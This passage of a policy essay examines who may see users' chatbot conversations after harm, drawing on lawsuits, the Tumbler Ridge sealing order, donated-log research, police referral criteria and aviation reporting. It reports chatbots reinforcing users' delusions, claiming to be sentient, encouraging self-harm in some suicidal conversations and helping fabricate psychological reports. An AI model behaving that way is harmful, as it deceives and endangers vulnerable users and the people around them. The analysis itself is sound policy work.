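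Some third parties want more disclosure. In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a California court for the complete chat logs of her former boyfriend. Her lawyers' filing, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Edelson PC, 2026), alleges that ChatGPT helped him produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. The filing also asked the court to make OpenAI notify any other potential victims in the logs. Doe thought the logs might show what he was planning to do to her, and that protecting his privacy left her unable to prepare for it.

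### Users accused of a crime

According to Edelson PC, police arrested Doe's former boyfriend in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to transfer him there, so in April the court ordered his release and the case against him ended. He wasn't a party to Doe's lawsuit, and it is hard to see whose consent could have counted as his.

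The judge didn't wait for it and ordered OpenAI to give Doe's legal team copies of the logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Giving the logs to her lawyers is a much smaller disclosure than publishing them.

Even a competent defendant's answer to a request for consent would be hard to interpret. A refusal may reflect a lawyer's advice, and a defendant who agrees may hope that a jury will blame the chatbot. Publication before a trial could influence jurors, and a defendant who is acquitted can't make the conversation private again. The GDPR also lets companies use data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law with safeguards allows it. A court is therefore usually better placed than an accused user to decide who sees the record.

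### Users who have died

The GDPR protects only living people, but it lets member states make their own rules for the dead, and a few have done so. Denmark, for example, extends data protection for ten years after death. Living relatives who appear in a dead person's conversation keep their own rights.

US health privacy law protects a dead patient's records for 50 years, and the executor can exercise the patient's rights over them. But the law seldom binds chatbot companies, so if a man described the same illness to his doctor and to a chatbot, usually only the doctor's notes would be protected.

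The deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams show how difficult it can be to decide whose consent counts. In August 2025 Soelberg, 56, killed Adams, his 83-year-old mother, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT about conspiracies against him. That December, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions and directed them at her. According to the complaint, she had never used ChatGPT.

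The estate says that OpenAI has declined to give it the full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). In its statement at the time, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and didn't address the merits of the allegations.

The complaint draws on what Soelberg had made public himself. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT, which told him that he wasn't mentally ill and that he had been chosen for a divine purpose. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. Either there was none or he didn't post it, and only the full record would settle the question. The estate's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Courthouse News, in *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), that the logs "promise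 to document that pattern in detail". This was a prediction, because he hadn't obtained the complete logs.

Those videos are doubtful evidence of consent. Soelberg chose to publish them, but apparently while experiencing the delusions they recorded. He also posted only some of his conversations, so the videos don't show that he consented to the release of the rest.

Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit against OpenAI in federal court on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April 2026, partly because the state case centres on the killing of Adams and the federal case on Soelberg's suicide.

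The two estates therefore have different claims to the same conversations. Only Soelberg's estate can argue that it speaks for the account holder, but Adams's estate has an interest in the conversations because they may help explain why he killed her. The estates could also disagree about publication if a passage helps one estate's case but embarrasses the other estate.

Most US states have adopted a model law on digital property, but it helps only a little. It gives an executor the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had agreed to this, for instance in a will or through an online tool. The executor can access most other digital files unless the person objected. It isn't obvious whether a dead user's messages with an AI system count as electronic communications or as other digital files.

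Providers can usually consult the record whatever the families decide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The two cases differ because Raine's parents were suing over the death of the user himself. Still, if a company can cite a dead user's conversations in its own defence, those on the other side need to be able to read them too, at least in confidence.

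### Consent for medical case reports

Doctors have long published case reports, each describing a single patient, often because the illness or the reaction to a drug was unusual. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, asks authors to leave out identifying details that aren't essential. If the patient could still be recognized, they must give written consent after seeing the manuscript.

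The committee also expects authors who alter identifying details to state that the changes don't distort the scientific meaning. The same rule would stop an editor from disguising the nurse by changing the length of her treatment.

*The BMJ* warns patients in its consent form that it can't guarantee their anonymity and that they can't withdraw consent once the article is published. A form for the nurse could include both warnings and attach the exact excerpt. She might approve the three messages about her tablets and strike out the one about her manager.

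This consent model is slow, and it suits a few instructive cases better than thousands of routine ones. It also relies on a doctor who knows the patient and owes them a duty of care. An AI provider has no such relationship with a user, and it has more reason than most doctors to want the case unpublished.

### Donated chat logs

Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations. The Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues is the best example so far. It examined "delusional spirals", in which a user and a chatbot build a false belief together over many messages.

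Between September 2025 and January 2026 the team invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to fill in a survey and upload their logs. It recruited through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details from the logs, with the participants' consent, before the researchers saw them. The team also accepted logs from family members, which must have been necessary for one user, who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

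The dataset contained 391,562 messages from 19 users, too many to read closely. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 labels by hand. Its labels matched theirs about 78% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

The researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to express affection.

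No provider had published anything comparable about individual cases. These logs show what a chatbot does over thousands of messages with one person, which a count of at-risk users, like OpenAI's, can't. The team de-identified the logs before analysing them and didn't release them in full, but it did publish short quotations and a summary of each case. Some participants had already told their stories to the press, so a determined reader could probably match a few summaries to names.

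Donation also has a practical weakness, because users can give only the records they can get. The researchers couldn't tell which model nine of the 19 participants had been talking to, though a provider's log would normally record this. In the British survey, only 46.9% of users knew that they could export their chats.

### How consent skews the evidence

People who agree to share a conversation differ from people who refuse. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only people "willing and able" to report harm, and they also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study can therefore show how a delusional spiral develops, but not how many users fall into one.

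Differences in consent rates can greatly distort the public record. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in a year, 600 through bad advice about medicines and 400 during a mental health crisis. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second agree to publication, the public file will contain 180 medicine cases and 20 crisis cases. Crisis cases would make up 10% of the file but 40% of the harm, so a reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that chatbots handle crises well.

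Something similar happened in medicine when a Canadian stroke registry asked patients for consent in the early 2000s. Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 7% of the patients who joined died in hospital, compared with about 22% of those who didn't. The sickest patients were often too ill to be asked, or died before anyone could ask them.

The bias could also run the other way. People who are suing or angry may be more eager to share than people who blame themselves. Without information about those who refused, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

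A mandatory confidential report can supply that information. If the regulator receives every serious case, it can publish totals for each type of harm alongside the few conversations that users have released, and state how many users refused. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and give independent researchers anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. This would cover many users who would never volunteer their data, with restricted access as the safeguard in place of a donor's consent.

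### Should the user have a veto?

One argument for letting a user block publication is that the user risks harm while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. If the nurse's conversation appears in print, she may lose her job or her privacy at home, and she can't undo the publication. A veto might also keep other users candid. For somebody hiding from a violent partner, the right to refuse could be a matter of physical safety.

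But the nurse's refusal could also affect people who ask the same question next week. If nobody learns of the fault, one of them may end up in hospital too, and nobody asked for their consent. A provider could also buy her veto by offering a settlement on condition that she keeps the conversation private, and she might sensibly accept because she needs the money. Even without a settlement, a company with something to hide could decline to comment "out of respect for the user's privacy".

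Specifying what the nurse can veto resolves much of this disagreement. Her messages belong to her, but the model's disregard for the length of a patient's treatment is a fact about a product. American device law already makes roughly this distinction. On the same principle, the nurse could prevent publication of her messages and any recognizable account of her life, but she couldn't stop the provider from reporting the incident or the regulator from warning other patients.

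Two kinds of case remain difficult. The first is when the press has already named the user, so withholding her words won't hide whom the finding concerns. The regulator should probably still publish the finding, but tell her first. The second is when the provider denies the fault and the user's words are the best proof. If an independent investigator reads them in confidence and that doesn't settle the matter, a judge could hear from her and then override her refusal to consent, provided the danger is serious and a less revealing account wouldn't be enough. Such cases are probably rare, though nobody has counted them.

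Many users will never answer a request for consent, because they have changed their email address or don't want to think about the incident again. Their silence shouldn't count as permission to publish their words, but it is no reason to delay the warning.

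## When courts and police receive the conversation

No AI incident rule requires a provider to publish a user's messages, but American lawsuits often make them public. A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, is normally open to everyone. If a family's lawyers quote a transcript in it, anyone can read the quotation, even if no regulator knows about the failure.

There are now many such complaints. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts may therefore soon consider similar claims in parallel. Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases for people who say technology companies harmed them, had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI with other lawyers. A San Francisco court is handling many of these together.

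In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits and posted the full complaints online. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in just three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). No official incident form collects this kind of detail. The count gives outsiders some idea of what the conversations were like, although it was selected by one side.

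### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over his suicide. Tech Justice Law linked to the complaint in its press release, so the public first read Adam's chats as his parents' lawyers had chosen to present them.

In November, OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It quoted some excerpts in its own public filing and described difficult facts about Adam's mental health. It gave the court the transcripts themselves under seal, so the judge and the parties could read them but the public couldn't. Journalists therefore couldn't check either side's selection, as *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* acknowledged.

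OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. That figure, the company's best known, shows why the selection matters, because it can be accurate and still settle very little. Suppose a chatbot writes 5,000 replies to someone, recommends help in 100 of them and encourages self-harm in 20. Each side can truthfully publish its own number, but readers couldn't tell from either number whether the chatbot recommended help before it encouraged self-harm, afterward, or in the same message.

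OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

By 17 December, OpenAI had added a note to its statement saying that the family wanted only selected parts of the transcripts to stay under seal and that the company would follow the court's decision. The parents were by then asking for more openness than OpenAI's filing had allowed. That weakens any claim that sealing the whole record was for the family's benefit, though nobody can know what Adam would have wanted.

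When people sue, the other side can also obtain chatbot conversations they never meant to use as evidence. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, alleging that their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation about something his father had said about a settlement. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes the case and a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public.

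His lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome. Still, a person with an embarrassing chat history has a reason not to sue, so the failures made public through lawsuits are a skewed sample, like those that users volunteer.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system had flagged her conversations several times and that employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

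On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. Another 27 people were injured.

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained all this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had seen no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to a chatbot. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria.

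The letter did not give the date of the change, and Global News asked for it but got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, it could have applied the new ones to accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon asked the company to do roughly that by reviewing every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsidering whether the police should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

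Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They allege negligence, both in not calling the police and in how ChatGPT responded to Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies. The chat logs are the main evidence for the allegation about ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI asked the court to keep the logs secret, but by then the magazine *Mother Jones* had revealed some of the conversations in two articles.

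### The order of 3 December 2026

In American courts, a protective order can keep almost any document confidential while the parties exchange evidence before trial. Once a document is filed and becomes part of the court's record, the public is presumed to have a right to see it, and anyone who wants it kept secret has to overcome that presumption. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from a copyright case in the same federal district, sets out the test, which can't be met with "vague boilerplate language" or by pointing to an existing protective order.

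Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not met this burden. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the company's grounds and her answers:

| OpenAI's ground for sealing | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The Stored Communications Act, which prohibits disclosing users' electronic communications | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |
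| British Columbia's privacy law | The reference was "vague", and in more than a month no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest |
| The ongoing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | The RCMP had not asked for sealing, and the provincial government opposed it |

She also called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate when the press had already published so many of the conversations.

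The finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter well beyond this case. The 1986 Act generally stops companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. Its exceptions include the user's consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but not civil lawsuits. If the Act covered ChatGPT, the families might have had great difficulty getting the logs from OpenAI.

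Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers a chatbot, and another company might argue the point better. The Act limits what a provider may volunteer to the police, and generally requires the police to get a warrant before they demand the contents of a message. If courts went further than Corley and held that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users would have to rely on the Constitution, state law and their provider's promises.

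The plaintiffs had asked for narrow redactions of their own, and Corley granted some of them. Passages with tactical or operational advice on explosives and other weapons stay sealed. Some identifying information also stays sealed, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

She refused another of the plaintiffs' requests, to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Her reason was that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. As with the nurse's mention of how long her treatment would last, removing the sensitive passage could also remove the evidence of the failure. That would usually be a reason to let a few people read the passage in confidence, but it is harder to keep ChatGPT's replies from the public when they are the subject of a public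 trial.

Corley set 8 December 2026 as the release date, but the full logs will probably take longer. Faisal reports that the plaintiffs were to file amended complaints with extensive quotations that day, and that the parties had seven days from the order to discuss redactions to the full logs and 14 days to file motions on anything they still wanted sealed.

Corley noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, but this is less convincing than her other answers. A classmate whom Van Rootselaar wrote about can't object to a passage they have never seen and may not know exists. Redacting identifying information should help if it covers people like that, though in a town this small, removing a name may not be enough to hide who they are.

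### Twenty million conversations from people outside the dispute

Van Rootselaar's conversations were central to the lawsuits over her crimes. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, courts ordered the company to keep and then hand over conversations from people not involved in the dispute.

*The New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT's replies drew on their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs, including chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that the company would normally have erased. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation (Law360, *OpenAI*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections in June (Belanger, *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, 2025).

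A ChatGPT user also tried to object, arguing that the order could amount to a nationwide surveillance programme. Wang disagreed, writing, "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency," in a ruling described in *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. She refused the request mainly because she considered users' privacy rights a side issue in a copyright case. That may be procedurally correct, but it left only OpenAI to speak in court for the people whose deleted chats were at stake.

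The publishers then asked for a sample of the logs. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. She found that the company had not explained how its users were at risk, given that a protective order limits who can read the logs and what they can do with them (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). She repeated that finding in December when she refused to reconsider the order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

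OpenAI had offered to run searches itself and hand over only what was relevant. It argued that a complete conversation reveals far more than a single reply, just as overhearing a whole discussion reveals more than hearing five seconds of it. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the demand covered highly personal conversations from people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) complained that Wang had called users' privacy concerns "sincere" and then minimised them.

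Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones the government taps, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. Jones Walker, a law firm, considers this distinction decisive. It is accurate but offers only a limited justification for disclosure, because users submitted their communications to get an answer from a chatbot. Under the theory of contextual integrity, that differs from submitting them to a newspaper's lawyers.

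Twenty million is a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If the total is 20 billion and the sample is random, each conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of selection. For someone with 500 conversations, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The sample left out deleted and temporary chats, as another law firm, Anderson Kill, notes, so people who had deleted a conversation got some protection.

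The copyright case exposed far more people than Tumbler Ridge did, but to far fewer readers. The publishers' lawyers and experts are bound by the protective order and have no interest in who asked ChatGPT a medical question, whereas anyone can read an unsealed court file. I would not rely on either comparison alone, but the number of conversations is a poor measure of the harm. Someone whose neighbours can read a single transcript may be hurt more than anyone whose conversations were among the 20 million in the copyright case.

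Disclosing users' conversations is harder to justify on relevance in the copyright case than in a lawsuit over a chatbot's dangerous replies, where the user's conversation is the event in dispute. Nearly all of the 20 million conversations in the copyright case are included so that statisticians can estimate how often something happened in the conversations outside the sample.

### Is user privacy a shield for providers?

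Critics suspect that providers invoke users' privacy mainly to protect themselves, and the Tumbler Ridge order considerably strengthens that suspicion. OpenAI wanted to seal everything, and the other side proposed the narrow redactions. OpenAI cited a police investigation that the police hadn't asked it to protect. It also cited the privacy law of a province that was suing it and wanted the logs opened. The user was dead, much of the material was already in the press, and the rest was likely to embarrass the company badly.

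OpenAI's other positions and practices are also hard to reconcile with a strict duty of confidence. It has argued that users consent to disclosure by accepting its terms, and it pays contractors to read some users' chats. It quoted Adam Raine's chats when they helped its defence, but it has declined to give Suzanne Adams's estate the full record of her son's chats.

The reply is that somebody has to object to disclosure, and usually only the provider can. Most users never learn that their conversations are part of a lawsuit, and the one who found out about the preservation order objected without success. A provider that handed over every log without objecting would be easier to sue and much worse for its users. In the copyright case, OpenAI made the same privacy arguments on behalf of millions of living people, and kept making them after losing several times.

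That isn't clear evidence of good faith, because the logs might also have helped the publishers win. A better test is a case in which secrecy hurts the provider. Raine comes close, because OpenAI believed that the full transcripts supported its defence and still filed them under seal. But publishing a dead boy's private messages to clear its own name would have made the company look dreadful, so even here protecting the user's privacy also served its interests.

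Excessive secrecy in court is also not unique to chatbots. In the Bartz case, the court complained that "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides", and the district judge denied every pending sealing motion. Lawyers ask for too much because asking takes little effort. In Walters's suit against OpenAI, a clinic at New York University's law school asked the court to unseal part of the record. Neither side opposed the request, and the court granted it after finding no harm to anyone's privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest (*Order Unsealing Records* (2025)).

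Nobody outside OpenAI can establish its motives, but a judge doesn't have to. Corley asked which passages would hurt whom, and the company couldn't say. A provider with a real concern about a user can answer that question. It can propose to black out the paragraph about a sister's illness and leave the chatbot's replies alone. It can also propose the same redactions in passages that help its own case. If it objects only to passages that embarrass it, or can't name anybody who would be harmed, the charge is probably fair.

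### Referral to the police

If OpenAI had told the police about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, the police might have prevented the shooting. But they would have had little reason to examine ChatGPT's replies, and the public would not have learned anything about those replies. Because a referral is about the user and not the system, a company can refer hundreds of users to the police without reporting any AI incidents.

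Two Florida cases show how differently referrals can turn out. In Palm Beach County, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, TechSpot reports. In September a woman told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company notified the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary.

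In the first case, the police found conduct outside the chat and a victim who needed to know about it. In the second, the reported evidence is what the woman typed to a chatbot. Some laws against threats assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it. Courts will have to decide whether a message to a chatbot counts under those laws.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, published in October 2026 by Minjong Cheon and colleagues at two Korean universities, proposes eight criteria for when a company should make such disclosures. They started from the principle that a provider should use conversations only to answer the user, and that any other use needs a justification. They derived the criteria from American rules that let doctors, therapists and email companies break a confidence to prevent serious harm.

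A referral that fails a "required" criterion can't be justified. One that fails a "presumptive" criterion needs a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. The "recommended" criteria add protection. Three of the researchers compared these criteria with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI:

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents state |
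|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Decision based on facts, by a person, with the decisive factors published | Required | Only OpenAI states that people decide; no company publishes the decisive factors |
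| Suitable recipient, so that self-harm doesn't go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
| Minimum information, with its types disclosed | Required | Only Microsoft names the types and limits the amount |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not a matter for companies |
| Notice in advance; notice to the user afterwards | Required; recommended | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure; no company promises notice afterwards |

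OpenAI ranks first, but its lead depends on which of its documents governs. Its safety notice limits referrals to cases of imminent and credible risk to other people. Its privacy policy, which it updated later, still allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes. The company does not state which document prevails. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the narrower notice. If the broader policy governs, no company limits its referrals to serious and imminent harm, and Microsoft also loses its credit for limiting the information.

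These findings cover what companies have published, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse. The three evaluators had also designed the criteria. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that the criteria are right.

Imminence is the criterion most open to dispute, and OpenAI relied on it when it stayed silent about Van Rootselaar. Automated detection had worked and people had read her messages, so the decision depended on where the company had set its threshold. Cheon and colleagues keep imminence as the normal rule but allow an exception when a conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out.

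Lowering the threshold further would catch more attackers, but it could also send the police far more innocent users than attackers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Suppose 100 of them are preparing an attack, and OpenAI's reviewers refer 90 of those to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the other users. The police would then receive about 8,090 names, of which only about one in 90 would belong to an attacker. All of these figures except the user count are invented, and the real error rate may be much lower. But the people wrongly referred would include novelists, people making dark jokes and people venting about a manager, and armed police would go to some of their homes.

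Users might also stop confiding in chatbots when they need help. The evidence for this comes from government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, for instance, people read fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects. The comparison is plausible, but no one has yet measured the effect among chatbot users.

Cheon and colleagues also want to separate preventing harm from punishing the user. A judge would have to approve using a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself, but prosecutors could use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. They base this proposal on an American law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. It would probably have changed little in the Palm Beach case, because the man had sent his former girlfriend anonymous messages. The woman who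 wrote to Claude would have had a hearing on whether her words alone could support a charge.

Companies could easily start publishing now how many times a year they report users to the police on their own initiative, and in how many of those cases police found a real danger. These totals would identify no one, and they would replace the invented error rate above with a real one. OpenAI has disclosed how many accounts it gives governments data about when they ask. There were more than 80 in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. It has not said how often it goes to the police without being asked.

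## Who should see which version of the record

Lawyers in the Tumbler Ridge cases can read everything Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT, while the public will get a version without the advice on weapons. Giving different audiences different versions of the same incident record is called graded access. An incident law could set the versions in advance, so that graded access doesn't depend on a lawsuit and nobody has to argue in court over details like the nurse's twins.

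### Four versions of one record

None of the AI incident laws in Europe or the United States sets up such a system. A workable one could have four levels, run by an incident body independent of the provider. The periods in the table are starting points, and nobody has tested them on AI incidents.

| Who gets access | What they see | What comes out first | Who decides | How long access lasts | Who can appeal |
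|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator with a legal duty of secrecy | Full log | Conversations unrelated to the incident | Incident body | Until the case closes; a sealed copy stays for five years | User or provider, to a court |
| Vetted researchers | Redacted record, on a secure computer | Names, places, exact dates, other people, and personal details that didn't affect the failure | Access panel with a privacy expert and a user representative | One approved project, up to a year | User, provider or a researcher whom the panel turned down |
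| Public | Reviewed narrative and fixed categories | The user's own words, unless the user consents | Incident body, after the user has seen the draft | Permanently, with corrections | User, before publication; anyone, if the body withholds the product or the fault |
| Affected user | Notice, their own transcript and the finding | Other people's data and unfixed security flaws | Nobody; the law requires it | As long as the record exists | User, to the data protection authority |

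In the nurse's case, the investigator would read her messages from Monday and Thursday, the note the chatbot saved in March and the model's settings. A researcher would read a version that calls her a "health worker" in an unnamed town but keeps the length of her treatment. The public would read that the model told an adult on long-term treatment to stop a medicine abruptly, although the user had already said how long the treatment would last.

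Different versions of the record can reveal more together than separately. If the public narrative gives the nurse's age and the researchers' version gives her job, anyone who has the two versions learns both facts. The simplest protection is to make each version by removing details from the next fuller one. Every detail in the public version then also appears in the researchers' version, so combining them reveals nothing beyond what the researchers' version already contains.

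The public record also needs a rule for counting. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. One entry per fault protects privacy better than one per person. Readers would learn more from a single entry on "advice to stop long-term medicines abruptly", with a count that rises as new cases arrive, than from 30 separate stories, and no one's case would have to be published on its own.

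Users should get a copy partly because they may be able to correct it. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that there may be no single truth about what happened in an incident involving both people and AI agents. The nurse might explain that she was asking about a different tablet from the one the investigator assumed, which nobody could have learned from the log.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an independent national regulator already decides which researchers can get data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.

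### How aviation protects the people in its reports

Aviation has long asked people to report failures that could embarrass them. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary findings within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, final findings within three months.

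The Regulation distinguishes two degrees of editing. "Disidentified" information has had personal data such as names and addresses removed. Anonymisation also removes anything else from which a reader could infer who was involved, including the name of the airline. National databases are not allowed to record any personal details. Manufacturers, airlines and universities can ask for information from a central European database, but they get only what their stated purpose requires. The public gets a yearly safety review with aggregated, anonymised figures.

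Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Outside criminal law, states may not open proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because somebody reported it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each member state must designate a body to which staff can complain if their employer retaliates.

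NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, started the programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. A pilot puts their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and send it back, and they keep no record of the pilot's identity. In the public database, a report gives the month but not the day, and the time only to within six hours. Analysts often replace the airport's code with "ZZZ" but keep much of the pilot's own narrative.

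The strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in five years. According to NASA, the programme has never revealed a reporter's identity.

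The comparison with chatbots fails because a pilot writes the account for safety analysts and chooses what to include, whereas the nurse was asking for advice and had no idea that an investigator might read her messages. She is more like a passenger, and the AI counterpart of the pilot is an engineer who notices that a model ignores the length of a treatment. An AI law could protect that engineer from retaliation without giving the company any immunity.

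The nurse needs a different protection. Suppose she had told the chatbot that she took a few of the tablets from her ward. An investigator has to read that message to establish what information the chatbot had, but passing it to her licensing board would punish her for having been harmed. A rule modelled on aviation would forbid any authority to use the record against the user, except in cases of serious crime or danger to someone's life.

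### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two AI companies began to let outsiders examine confidential material on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore examine the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. The same reasoning underlies confidential incident investigation.

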